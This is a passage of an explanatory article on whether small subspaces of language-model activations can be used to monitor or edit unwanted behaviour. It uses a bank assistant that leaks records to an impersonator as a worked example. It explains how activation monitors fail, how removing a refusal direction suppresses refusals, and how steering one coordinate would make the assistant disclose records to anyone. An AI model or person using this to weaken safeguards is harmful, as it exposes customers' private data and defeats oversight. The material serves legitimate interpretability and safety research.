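# Monitoring and editing unwanted language model behaviour through small subspaces of its activations

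## Activations, features and subspaces

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. It converts the text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists over dozens of steps called layers, and turns the result into a probability for each possible next word. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these intermediate numbers stand for.

Language models sometimes do things their developers don't want, like explaining how to commit a crime or disclosing a customer's private data to a stranger. If such a behaviour depends on a small part of the model's internal numbers, software could warn of the behaviour by reading those numbers and prevent it by changing them. Here "a small part" means a subspace with few dimensions, in the linear algebra sense.

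### Activations and the residual stream

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it holds one list of numbers per token, called an activation. Each activation has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and thousands in larger models. Just as two numbers mark a point on graph paper and three mark a point in a room, 768 numbers mark a point in a space with 768 dimensions. The algebra is the same, so readers can safely picture three dimensions.

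The usual account of how layers change these numbers goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At each token position, a single vector called the residual stream passes through all the layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Some layers also bring in information from earlier tokens. The stream is therefore a running sum, and a later layer can use an earlier layer's output only through that sum.

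*Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* (Işık, 2026), a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives the example of a layer processing an input that contains the name Michael Jordan. The layer multiplies the activation x by a table of weights, where each row tests for "Michael", "Jordan", or the two together. For each positive test, the layer adds a column from a second table, and the sum of these columns, z, represents "plays basketball". The new activation is y = x + z.

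Each test in this example is a dot product, which means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In the writing step, as *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes it, each neuron, the smallest unit in such a layer, adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires.

### Directions, subspaces and projection

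A direction is a line through zero in the space of all possible activations. A vector q of length 1 specifies the direction, and the dot product of q with an activation h gives how far h extends along that line. A subspace is the set of all sums of multiples of a few such vectors. Two independent vectors give a plane, and k give a subspace of dimension k.

The projection of h is the part of h that lies in the subspace. To compute it, choose k perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace and write them as the columns of a matrix Q. Then

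Ph = QQᵀh.

Reading from the right, Qᵀh takes the dot product of h with each column, and Q uses those k numbers to build a vector back up. Take h = (5, 0, 2) and a plane with columns (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The dot products are 3 and 2, so

Ph = 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.8, 2.4, 2).

The remainder, h − Ph = (3.2, −2.4, 0), is perpendicular to the plane. Any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors in the plane would give the same Ph, so the projection depends on the subspace, not on the axes chosen for it.

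Most of the experiments in this area use one of five tools.

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, often with nothing more than a dot product and a threshold.
- Ablation removes a component of an activation, which in the example leaves (3.2, −2.4, 0), or replaces that component with its average over many inputs.
- Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs.
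- An interchange intervention replaces one component with the value it takes on another input, so that h becomes (h − Ph) + Ph′, where h′ is the activation on the other input.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

There is some evidence that models use small subspaces as channels between layers. *Talking Heads* traced how two language models write features into low-dimensional subspaces that later layers read, such as a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2.

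### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the activations represent. The working assumption in much of the field is that each feature has its own direction. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write this as

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M,

where aᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, the features with nonzero z might include tennis, each player's name, an event in England and a decisive victory. Nearly all the others would be zero.

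The number of features M is far larger than the number of dimensions d, but a d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis is that the model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. If dot products of up to some small δ are acceptable, the number of available directions grows exponentially with d, roughly as e^(Cdδ²) for some constant C. This follows from a classical lemma that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) apply to language models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

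Superposition causes interference between features. If the directions of two features have a dot product of 0.1 and both features are present at strength 1, reading along one direction gives 1.1 instead of 1. A few such errors do little harm, but thousands at once would obscure the signal, so superposition only works if few features are active on any one input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) studies mathematically how many features fit into d dimensions if only a few are active at a time and a linear readout must recover them.

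Because of interference, deleting a subspace to remove some features can damage others. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, warn against assuming that a subspace spanned by some features is dedicated to them, since many other features may overlap with it.

Researchers disagree about how much superposition affects individual neurons. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the classic evidence for it, and estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative firing separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai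 (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. That number rises with model size, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if every neuron had a single clear function, the residual stream would still be crowded, because a model has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions and their output vectors would have to overlap.

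### Features that need more than one dimension

A single number along one direction works well for a property like "mentions tennis", but less well for the day of the week, because the days form a cycle and positions along a line do not.

Engels and colleagues therefore define a feature more generally, as a function f that assigns a list of numbers to every input in some set. The feature is active on that set, and the length of the list is its dimension. On its own this is too generous, since anyone could staple two unrelated one-dimensional features together and call the result two-dimensional. So there is a test. Rotate and shift the coordinates of f in any way, then cut the list into two shorter lists, a and b. Let p be the probability distribution of the values over the inputs where f is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation, shift and cut makes at least one of these true:

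- p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), meaning that a and b are statistically independent. Such a feature is separable.
- p(a, b) = w·p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p(a, b), with w between 0 and 1 and no overlap between the two terms. Here δ(b) puts all its weight on b = 0, and the p(a, b) on the right covers only the remaining inputs. On a share w of inputs, in other words, b vanishes and a lower-dimensional feature does all the work. Such a feature is a mixture.

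A feature is irreducible if no rotation, shift and cut turns it into either a separable pair or a mixture. Latitude and longitude are a separable pair because, although they occur together, in the idealised case one gives no information about the other. Dog breed, with a separate axis for each breed, is a mixture because the breeds never occur together.

A circle passes the test. The coordinates of its points, (cos θ, sin θ), are not independent, because if the first is 0.62, the second must be about 0.78 or −0.78. Rotating the circle gives the same circle, so no rotation makes the coordinates independent. The circle isn't a mixture either, since a straight line meets it in at most two points. Strictly, this argument needs a continuous circle. Seven separate points would fail the test, because a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the cases.

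Real data never meets such a definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced it with two scores. One is the smallest amount of information that a and b share under any rotation. The other is the largest fraction of points that fit into a thin straight band. They applied both to GPT-2, after grouping similar sparse autoencoder directions. Days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle, and all three ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups. The weekday group scored 0.95 bits of shared information, but a thin band could still hold 47.5% of its points, so "irreducible" is a matter of degree here. The search found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and Engels and colleagues do not know whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

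Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circular arrangement of months to the training text. How often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, and they prove that this symmetry produces the circle in simple word-embedding models. The circle remains even if one deletes every sentence in which two months appear together. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including one that puts celestial objects on a sphere. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, found that time-related features form lines and clusters as well as circles, and that these shapes are stable across model families and sizes.

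### Moving a model around the week

Finding a circle in a model's activations does not prove that the model computes with it. GPT-2 has a clean circle of weekdays but gets only 8 of 49 weekday addition problems right. Engels and colleagues therefore tested two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", covering all seven days and durations from one to seven days. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 correctly and Llama 29. On the equivalent problems with months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama 143.

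Engels and colleagues intervened at the token that names the starting day. They first found the five directions along which activations at that token vary most. They then fitted a linear probe within those five directions that maps each activation to its day's position on a circle, (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α numbers the days from 0 to 6. To change the day, they set the two circle coordinates to the position of a different day, calculated from the formula rather than copied from another run of the model. They replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all prompts, so that no other trace of the original day at that token could influence the answer. If the prompt asks for two days from Monday and the intervention moves the point to Thursday, the answer should shift from Wednesday to Saturday.

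The model's answer shifted, as measured by the gap between its scores for the old and new answers, averaged over all the swaps. In early layers, moving the point on the circle had almost as large an effect as replacing the whole activation with the other day's. It also usually had a larger effect than swapping all five directions, though that comparison is a little unfair because the five-direction swap left the rest of the activation in place, including any traces of the old day. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token and the activation at the original position no longer affects the answer.

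Two further checks make it less likely that the result is an accident of the fitting. First, Engels and colleagues moved the point in Mistral to many angles and distances from the centre of the circle, and the results indicate that the angle encodes the day. Second, they repeated the original intervention with the plane from the sparse autoencoder. A more negative average gap means a stronger push toward the new answer. At layer 8 the gap was −2.01 for this plane, compared with −2.58 for the plane fitted directly to the prompts. When they applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the fitted plane had no useful effect, while the autoencoder's plane still reached −2.32.

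So in the early layers this plane is enough to carry the starting day. The experiment removed any other traces of the day, so it cannot show whether the model normally relies on them too.

### One circle or many directions

One can also describe the same circle using only one-dimensional features. Each ray from zero through a point on the circle has a fixed meaning, such as "Tuesday". Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), observes that a multi-dimensional feature is then something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional ones. Olah also thinks the number of dimensions matters less than whether features behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Circular features can do both, so most existing methods would still apply.

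Peng and colleagues make the newest version of the objection. They trained sparse autoencoders on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and picked out twelve month-related features from the largest autoencoder for one of the models. They then fed in all 366 calendar dates and recorded only how strongly each of the twelve features fired. Those twelve numbers were enough to recover the curved arrangement of the dates. They also prove that if activations are sums of a few features from a well-behaved dictionary, and the features combine freely enough, then no other dictionary is equally economical. About 70% of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had a match in every larger one, which supports the idea of a fixed dictionary.

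This shows that the redescription is possible, but not that the one-dimensional pieces are the real ones. Peng and colleagues chose the twelve features by inspection and did not intervene on them. The theorem's condition also looks doubtful for features that divide up a single quantity. A line of text can't be 20 and 120 characters long at once, so features for those two lengths never combine. When Engels and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points from an artificial circle, the dictionary directions spread out around the circle with no natural choice of position.

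Olah suggests looking at continuity. If a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours one continuous feature over seven separate ones. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test at layer 30 of Mistral and found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day toward its neighbours on the circle. This result covers one layer of one model, and the question is still disputed. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), whose title disputes the ring reading, tests that reading by steering a model along a closed curve through the seven weekday averages.

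Different descriptions of the same activations are useful for different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides when to break a line in fixed-width text, which requires a running count of characters. They described that count as ten features that each respond to a range of lengths, as a six-dimensional subspace, as a curve inside that subspace, and as 150 probes, one per length. The features were useful for exploring the model, the curve for understanding the computation, and the subspace for interventions. Deleting the subspace had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing only the part of the activations in those six dimensions with the average for a different count was enough to change where the model broke the line.

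In the same study, a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, even though the model does not represent the count along a single line. A single direction found this way could therefore be useful for monitoring the model but a poor guide to editing it.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steered activations from one weekday to another in 50 small steps. The model's answers passed through the days in order when the steps followed the curve through the days, but jumped between non-adjacent days when the steps followed a straight line, because the line crosses the middle of the circle that the days form, where no day lies.

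On an ideal weekday circle with Monday at angle zero, Tuesday has coordinates (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday has (0.62, −0.78). A probe that reads only the first coordinate gets 0.62 for both days, so its output cannot distinguish them. If an edit deletes only that coordinate, the second still differs between the two days (0.78 and −0.78), and any later layer can use the difference. To hide the day, an edit has to remove at least the whole plane.

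## The argument, with a user-identity feature as the example

Suppose a bank's chat assistant represents which customer is writing to it in a plane much like the one for weekdays, and gives out an account record only if that representation is close enough to the one for the account's owner. If the representation is wrong, a stranger could get the record. Software that reads the plane might detect the error in time, and software that overwrites the plane might stop the assistant from sending the record. The example is simple enough to check every step of the argument with arithmetic, including the steps that fail.

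In an appendix on broader impacts in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) writes that isolating a compact subspace that controls a behaviour provides "both a lever for altering it and a means of auditing it". The supporting language-model experiments concern grammar and names in short sentences. The same idea applies to a leak of private data only if five things are true.

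### The premises

1. The behaviour depends on a variable inside the model.
2. The variable occupies a small subspace, and the subspace stays the same across inputs.
3. Researchers can find the subspace.
4. Readings from the subspace separate the bad cases from the good ones.
5. Little else that the model does depends on the subspace.

Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, spell out what it means for a behaviour to depend on internal variables. Call the input x, sort the model's responses into a few classes c, and let z be the variables in question. The condition is

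c ⊥ x | z,

which means that anyone who knows z learns nothing more about c from the rest of the input. Their running example is a model that reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It tends to answer yes for lawyers and doctors and no for painters and teachers. For accountants and lecturers, who fall in between, the answer varies with gender. Here z contains both occupation and gender, although a researcher who tested only lawyers would conclude that gender makes no difference.

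If the condition still holds when someone sets z by hand, then fixing z at one value z* gives every input the same probability of the unwanted behaviour, and an engineer can choose a z* that makes this probability low. But the condition can hold in ordinary data and fail when someone sets z. For example, a model might keep two copies of a variable and use only one. The unused copy would predict the behaviour just as well, but editing it would not change the behaviour.

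Preventing the behaviour also requires that the model can't produce it in another way. In a name-prediction task, Schiffman found subspaces where reversing the contents flipped the model's answer, but deleting the contents left the answer largely intact. This suggests that other parts of the model carry the same information.

The premise about location is that the subspace is small and stays in the same place when the value it holds changes. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, give a reason to expect this. Values that never occur together, such as Alice and Bob as the subject of the same sentence, hardly interfere with each other, so a model can pack them tightly into a subspace of their own. In a small artificial network that they trained, twenty mutually exclusive features shared five dimensions. The identities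 of a bank's customers are also mutually exclusive, as long as only one person is typing.

Huang and Hahn then divided GPT-2 Small's activations into subspaces without specifying in advance what each subspace should represent. Nine of the eleven subspaces in one layer had a recognisable meaning, and most kept it across inputs. One with 64 dimensions held the previous token. But another changed meaning: it recorded repetition if a fairly rare token had already occurred, and otherwise held the current token. An identity subspace that changed in this way would hold the customer's identity on some inputs and something unrelated on others, where a monitor would misread it.

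Names were also less concentrated in a single subspace than some other information. Huang and Hahn swapped the contents of one subspace at a time and scored how unequal the effects were, from 0 if every subspace mattered equally to nearly 1 if only one mattered. They regard a score above 0.6 as satisfactory. The previous token scored 0.89. The name of a sentence's subject scored 0.50, which rose to 0.55 after adjusting for the size of the subspaces and to 0.79 after adjusting for their variance.

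Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, tested the first three premises together, but on a useful skill rather than an unwanted behaviour. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts with several worked examples of one relation, then lowered its accuracy by corrupting the examples so that they no longer agreed. Copying a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, from the intact run into the corrupted run restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Copying everything outside that subspace restored none of it, and copying random subspaces of the same size had little effect. Tang and colleagues do not conclude that the whole computation is low-dimensional.

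The last two premises lack comparable general evidence because whether they hold depends on the behaviour. Because of superposition, much else in the model may depend on a subspace even if it is small.

### Monitoring and editing need different premises

| Premise | Does a monitor need it? | Does an edit to every input need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour depends on the variable | No, but it makes the monitor more robust | Yes, and there must be no other route |
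| The subspace is small and stays the same | It must stay the same, but needn't be small | It must stay the same, and small size limits side effects |
| Researchers can find the subspace | Yes | Yes |
| Readings separate bad cases from good | Yes | No |
| Little else depends on the subspace | No | Yes |

A monitor can work by correlation alone, as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. But the correlation may fail on new kinds of input, which is less likely if the behaviour depends on the variable. An engineer can apply an edit to every input without identifying the bad cases, but editing only the bad cases requires all five premises.

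*A necessity check for linear safety probes* shows that a direction can work for monitoring a behaviour but not for editing it. A common way to find such a direction is to take the average activation on prompts that trigger the behaviour and subtract the average on prompts that don't. Deleting this direction suppressed refusals in Llama 3 but not in Gemma 2, where the effect was three percentage points the wrong way. The proposed explanation is that the two sets of prompts also differ in something incidental, such as formality or sentence length, which can dominate the direction, so that deleting it removes the incidental part and leaves most of what drives the behaviour.

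Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe the opposite failure. Editing a subspace can make a model behave as if a feature had changed when the edit has actually activated a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Suppose the bank's assistant has a coordinate that is zero on every ordinary input but would trigger disclosure if someone set it to 1. Editing that coordinate would change the assistant's behaviour, but monitoring it would detect nothing in normal use.

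Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, count targeted repairs among the most useful things interpretability could offer, but describe them as "not yet fully practical". Their criteria for success include outperforming standard methods, such as prompting and further training, and preserving the model's other capabilities. These criteria are stricter than showing that an edit changes a behaviour, and they are the relevant ones for the bank.

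### Who is writing, and who the model represents

"User identity" can refer to several things that a bank would distinguish. One is who is actually typing, Ana or Ben. The model has no direct access to this fact, so it computes a representation of the user from the text of the conversation and whatever the bank's software adds. We can call this representation the model's belief, and it can be false. Who is actually typing can affect the model's behaviour only through the text the model receives.

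Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found linear directions in the residual streams of several chatbots that correspond to implicit inferences about key attributes of the user. The experiments in *What gives you away* change exactly one cue in a user's message, such as emojis or "colour" for "color", and measure how the model's estimate of the user changes. Attributes can narrow down who is writing, but they don't identify a single bank customer when thousands of the bank's customers write British English without emojis.

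The closest published work to the bank example is *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*. It describes users by their knowledge, intent, emotion and beliefs, and reports that models encode these personas in coherent low-dimensional subspaces. Projections onto directions in the subspaces predict whether a model will refuse a particular prompt, and interventions along those directions shift the profile that the model infers. This gives some support to the idea that what a model infers about the user affects its safety behaviour. But two customers can have the same persona, so persona alone can't determine whose records a bank may give to a user.

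The data may also concern someone other than the user. For example, a father might ask about his adult daughter's savings. Whether he has permission to see the answer depends on law, contracts and the bank's own rules. Ana's accountant may be entitled to see Ana's records, and Ana may have no right to see the fraud team's notes about her. Models may represent some of this, and *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) reports that representing norms about who may receive what information takes several directions, not one.

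### The example in numbers

Give the bank four customers. In the identity plane, the model represents Ana, the account owner, at (1, 0), Ben at (0, 1), Chloe at (−1, 0) and Dev at (0, −1). Call these two coordinates z₁ and z₂. A third coordinate, z₃, is 1 if the user asks for a private record and 0 otherwise. The model discloses the record if

3z₁ + 2z₃ − 4 > 0.

When Ana asks for the record, she scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 and gets it. If she asks only about opening hours, she scores −1 and the model discloses nothing. Ben and Dev score −2 when they ask for the record, and Chloe scores −5, so the model refuses all three. Identity affects the outcome only when the user asks for the record, much as gender made a difference only for accountants and lecturers.

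The leak also "depends on" different variables in different comparisons. Goyal and colleagues say that a variable differentiates two classes of response if it is the only one whose value can be swapped to turn one class into the other. The variable z₁ differentiates disclosing the record from refusing a request for it, and z₃ differentiates disclosing it from ordinary chat, in which no one requests it. If a researcher puts refusals and ordinary chat into one "no leak" class, neither variable differentiates that class from disclosure, because changing either one is enough to stop the disclosure.

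Now Ben writes in Ana's style, mentions her street and her dog, and signs with her name. The model represents him at (0.9, 0.1), close to Ana's position. His score is 2.7 + 2 − 4 = 0.7, so he gets the record.

An engineer could respond by ablating the identity plane. If the four customers write equally often, their average position is (0, 0), so the engineer sets z₁ and z₂ to 0 on every input. Everyone who asks for the record now scores 2 − 4 = −2.

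| Who asks for the record | Identity coordinates | Score | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | 1 | −2 |
| Ben | (0, 1) | −2 | −2 |
| Chloe | (−1, 0) | −5 | −2 |
| Dev | (0, −1) | −2 | −2 |
| Ben, posing as Ana | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.7 | −2 |

The leak has stopped, but Ana can no longer get her own record. The edit removes the information the model used to tell customers apart, so the model can't treat Ana and Ben differently.

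Setting only z₁ to 0 would do less damage. The disclosure rule contains z₁ but not z₂, so everyone would still get −2. Ben and Dev would keep their different values of z₂, and the assistant could still greet them by name, although Ana and Chloe would both be at (0, 0). The subspace a behaviour depends on can therefore be smaller than the subspace that holds the feature.

The same control can also set z₁ to 1 on every input. Every request then scores 1, and the assistant gives the record to anyone who asks. Schiffman also raises the risk that someone with access to a model's activations and gradients could use the method to weaken safeguards that depend on a low-dimensional subspace.

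Four customers at the corners of a square are a slightly special case. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes each customer's two coordinates either 0.71 or −0.71, with a different combination of signs for each customer. If the customers write equally often, the two coordinates are independent, so by the definition of Engels and colleagues they are two separable yes-or-no features rather than one irreducible two-dimensional feature. The calculations above don't change, because the plane is the same.

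### Catching the impostor

A monitor that reads only z₁ can't identify the user, because Ben and Dev both have the value 0. If it reads both coordinates, it can pick the nearest customer. The point (0.9, 0.1) is 0.14 away from Ana and 1.27 away from Ben, so it decodes the user as Ana. This correctly reads the model's belief, but it is no use as a warning, because Ana would produce the same result.

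A stricter threshold would catch Ben but could also flag Ana. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm whenever someone asks for a record with z₁ below 0.95. That catches Ben at 0.9. But the model won't represent Ana at exactly (1, 0) every time. If she writes in a hurry from a borrowed phone, it might represent her at (0.8, 0), which still scores 0.4 and gets her the record, but also raises the alarm. Lowering the threshold enough to let her through would also let Ben through.

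If Ben imitates Ana by sending exactly the text she would have sent, and the bank's software adds nothing to distinguish them, the model performs the same calculation on the same tokens and every activation is identical. No function of the activations, linear or otherwise, can distinguish the two people. The monitor's readings therefore do not separate the bad case from the good one, even though the behaviour depends on the identity plane and the monitor reads that plane perfectly.

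A bank can get the missing information from its login record. Suppose Ben logged in to his own account before he started posing as Ana. The monitor raises an alarm because the login record shows Ben but the decoded identity is Ana. When the real Ana writes from the borrowed phone, both are Ana and the monitor raises no alarm. No threshold on z₁ could get both cases right. The comparison fails if Ben has stolen Ana's password, because the login then matches the decoded identity and he gets her record.

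The login record also allows a better edit. The software can move each user to the position of the customer who logged in, instead of to (0, 0). The activation h becomes (h − Ph) + Qu, where u holds that customer's two coordinates. Ben then scores −2 however well he imitates Ana, and Ana scores 1 and gets her record. For this edit, the researchers have to know each customer's position in the plane as well as the plane itself.

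A bank that trusts its login system could check the login before passing the record to the model, so that the model would have nothing to leak. Where that is possible, it is a better safeguard than reading activations. The identity plane is more useful if the private data are already in the model's input, for example in a conversation memory that a family shares, or if the bank wants to find out how easily impersonators can fool its assistant.

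### Whose record it is

So far, the requested record has always been Ana's. But z₃ only marks that the user is asking for a private record, and the rule doesn't depend on whose record it is. If Ana asks for Chloe's record, she scores 1 and the model leaks it to her, even though it has identified her correctly. The monitor raises no alarm because the decoded identity matches the login.

To prevent this, the model needs a second position, for the person the record concerns. Write u for the user's coordinates and s for that person's coordinates, using the same four positions for both. The dot product u·s is 1 if they are the same person and 0 or −1 if they are not, so a more sensible rule is

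3(u·s) + 2z₃ − 4 > 0.

Now Ana scores 1 if she asks for her own record, −2 if she asks for Ben's or Dev's, and −5 if she asks for Chloe's. The other customers can get their own records too. The original rule is the special case where s is always Ana's position.

A monitor for this kind of leak is harder to build, because no linear probe on the coordinates of u and s can separate matches from mismatches. Of the sixteen pairs of user and record, four are matches and twelve are mismatches, and every coordinate averages to zero over each group. A linear probe's output at the average of several points is the average of its outputs at those points. If its output were above the threshold for every match and below it for every mismatch, its output at zero would have to be both above and below the threshold. The monitor therefore needs either a nonlinear probe or a later layer where the model has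 already computed whether the user and record match.

Even a perfect match detector would refuse Ben if he were Ana's accountant and had her written consent, because u·s would still be 0 and he would score −2. Permissions like his form a table of sixteen yes-or-no entries, which is stored in the bank's database and can change whenever a customer signs a form. Unless the relevant entry is in the model's input, the model can't reliably give the right answer.

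## What it means for a subspace to mediate a behaviour

A subspace mediates a behaviour if the input's causal effect on that behaviour passes through it. The bank assistant's disclosure rule specifies which coordinates a leak depends on. Nobody has such a rule for a real model, so researchers change the model's activations and measure how its output changes. There are several such tests, and a subspace can pass one and fail another.

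### Indirect effects

The basic measurement comes from causal mediation analysis, which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use to organise their survey of the field. Run the model on an input x and record some number m that describes the output. Then run it again on the same input, but set the internal variable z to a different value. The indirect effect is the difference,

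IE = m(x | z = a) − m(x | do(z = b)),

where a is the value z takes by itself and b is the replacement. The "do" means that someone sets z by hand. Choosing another input on which z happens to equal b would change many other things as well.

When Ana asks the bank's assistant for her record, her disclosure score is 1. Setting z₁ to 0 lowers it to −2, an indirect effect of 3. Setting z₁ to −1, Chloe's value, lowers it to −5, an indirect effect of 6. So the size of the effect depends on the replacement, which is usually the value on another input, an average over many inputs, or zero. What m measures also matters. If Ana only asks about opening hours, setting z₁ to 0 again lowers her score by 3, but the assistant discloses nothing with or without this change.

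### Necessity, sufficiency and control

Let P be the projection onto a subspace and μ the average activation. Most tests use one of three edits to an activation h:

- keep only the subspace: μ + P(h − μ)
- remove the subspace: h − P(h − μ)
- flip the subspace: h − 2P(h − μ)

A subspace is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour continues when only the subspace is kept, and necessary if the behaviour stops when the subspace is removed. It gives control if changing its contents changes the behaviour as predicted. Flipping is the crudest way to change the contents, and an interchange intervention (patching) is more precise.

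In the bank example, setting z₁ to 0 and to 1 showed that it is necessary for disclosure and gives control over it. But z₁ is not sufficient, because disclosure also depends on z₃. If half of all messages ask for the record, the average of z₃ is 0.5. Keeping only z₁ and replacing z₃ with this average gives Ana 3 + 1 − 4 = 0, which is just short of disclosure.

Conversely, a subspace can be sufficient for a behaviour and give control over it without being necessary. For example, a model might choose between two answers by the sign of 2a + b, where a and b are both 1 for the first answer and both −1 for the second. When the first answer is correct, the score is 3. Keeping only a gives 2, so a is sufficient. Flipping a gives −1, which changes the answer, so a gives control. Removing a gives 1, so b alone still produces the right answer and a isn't necessary.

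These are all properties of the subspace as a whole. As Schiffman notes, passing the tests does not show that every dimension in the subspace is needed, that the rest of the activation contains no information about the task, or that the edited activations resemble ordinary ones.

### Why an accurate probe shows none of these

A probe can read a copy of a variable that the model never uses, so its accuracy can't establish necessity, sufficiency or control.

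Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how large the gap can be. They told Google's Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and took a published probe for truth. They split the activations into sparse autoencoder features and ranked these once by how closely they align with the probe and once by how strongly they affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in each ranking included 12 in common, compared with 0.61 expected by chance. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating a matched set that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

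Part of this difference is built in, since the shared features were chosen for their influence on the answer. It shrank to 12% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. The more informative result is that ablating the probe-only features moved the probe's reading by 24%, compared with only 5% for the shared features, even though ablating the shared features changed the answers more.

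How researchers fit a probe also matters. Ordinary least squares, the standard method, computes the probe's weights as

w = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy,

where the rows of H are activations with their average subtracted and y holds the labels. The inverse magnifies directions along which the activations barely vary, so a tiny accidental correlation there can get a large weight. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that such probes decode the target but that interventions along their directions fail. In a toy transformer this happened even with exhaustive data, so sampling error can't be the only cause. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave directions that mostly did work under intervention, provided that the researchers also used interventions to choose the size of the penalty.

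### Algorithmic Core Extraction

Schiffman's five-step method, Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE), searches for directions that are both active (activations vary along them) and relevant (the output responds to them).

1. Run the model on N inputs, record the D numbers at one layer, subtract the average activation, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix H.
2. Choose K output numbers that define the task, such as the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". For each input, compute the gradient of these numbers, which gives their sensitivity to each coordinate of the activation. Stack the gradients as the rows of a matrix J.
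3. Compute the singular value decomposition HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ. Each entry of HJᵀ is the dot product of one input's activation with one gradient, and the decomposition sorts the patterns in this table by strength.
4. Take the first r columns of U and map them back into activation space. The columns of HᵀUᵣ span the candidate subspace, which Schiffman calls the core.
5. Test the core by keeping it, removing it and, in the language models, flipping it.

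A small example shows why both matrices are needed. Suppose four inputs have activations (3, 0, 1), (3, 0, −1), (−3, 0, 1) and (−3, 0, −1), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the gradient is always (0, 2, 1). Variation alone would pick out the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the output, and the gradient alone would pick out mostly the second, which never varies. Every column of HJᵀ is (1, −1, 1, −1), and multiplying Hᵀ by that column gives (0, 0, 4). The core is therefore the third coordinate, the only one that both varies and affects the output.

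The core can fail step 5 because steps 1 to 4 don't use ablation results, except sometimes to set the size r. Schiffman set r by ablation in some cases and by a gap in the singular values in others.

ACE also avoids the trouble with least-squares probes. For a yes-or-no task with a least-squares readout w, ACE's first direction is HᵀHw. The factor HᵀH cancels the inverse in w and leaves Hᵀy, which points along the difference between the two classes' average activations, the direction many steering methods use.

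Schiffman first tried the method on tiny transformers with 64-dimensional activations, trained to predict a random sequence with four states. Keeping only a three-dimensional core of the activations preserved the models' accuracy of 74.8%. Removing the core reduced accuracy to between 24% and 26%, about the 25% expected from guessing, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. Three models trained from different random starting points had nearly perpendicular cores, even though these carried almost the same information. A subspace found in one model therefore can't simply be reused in another.

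### Grammatical number in one dimension

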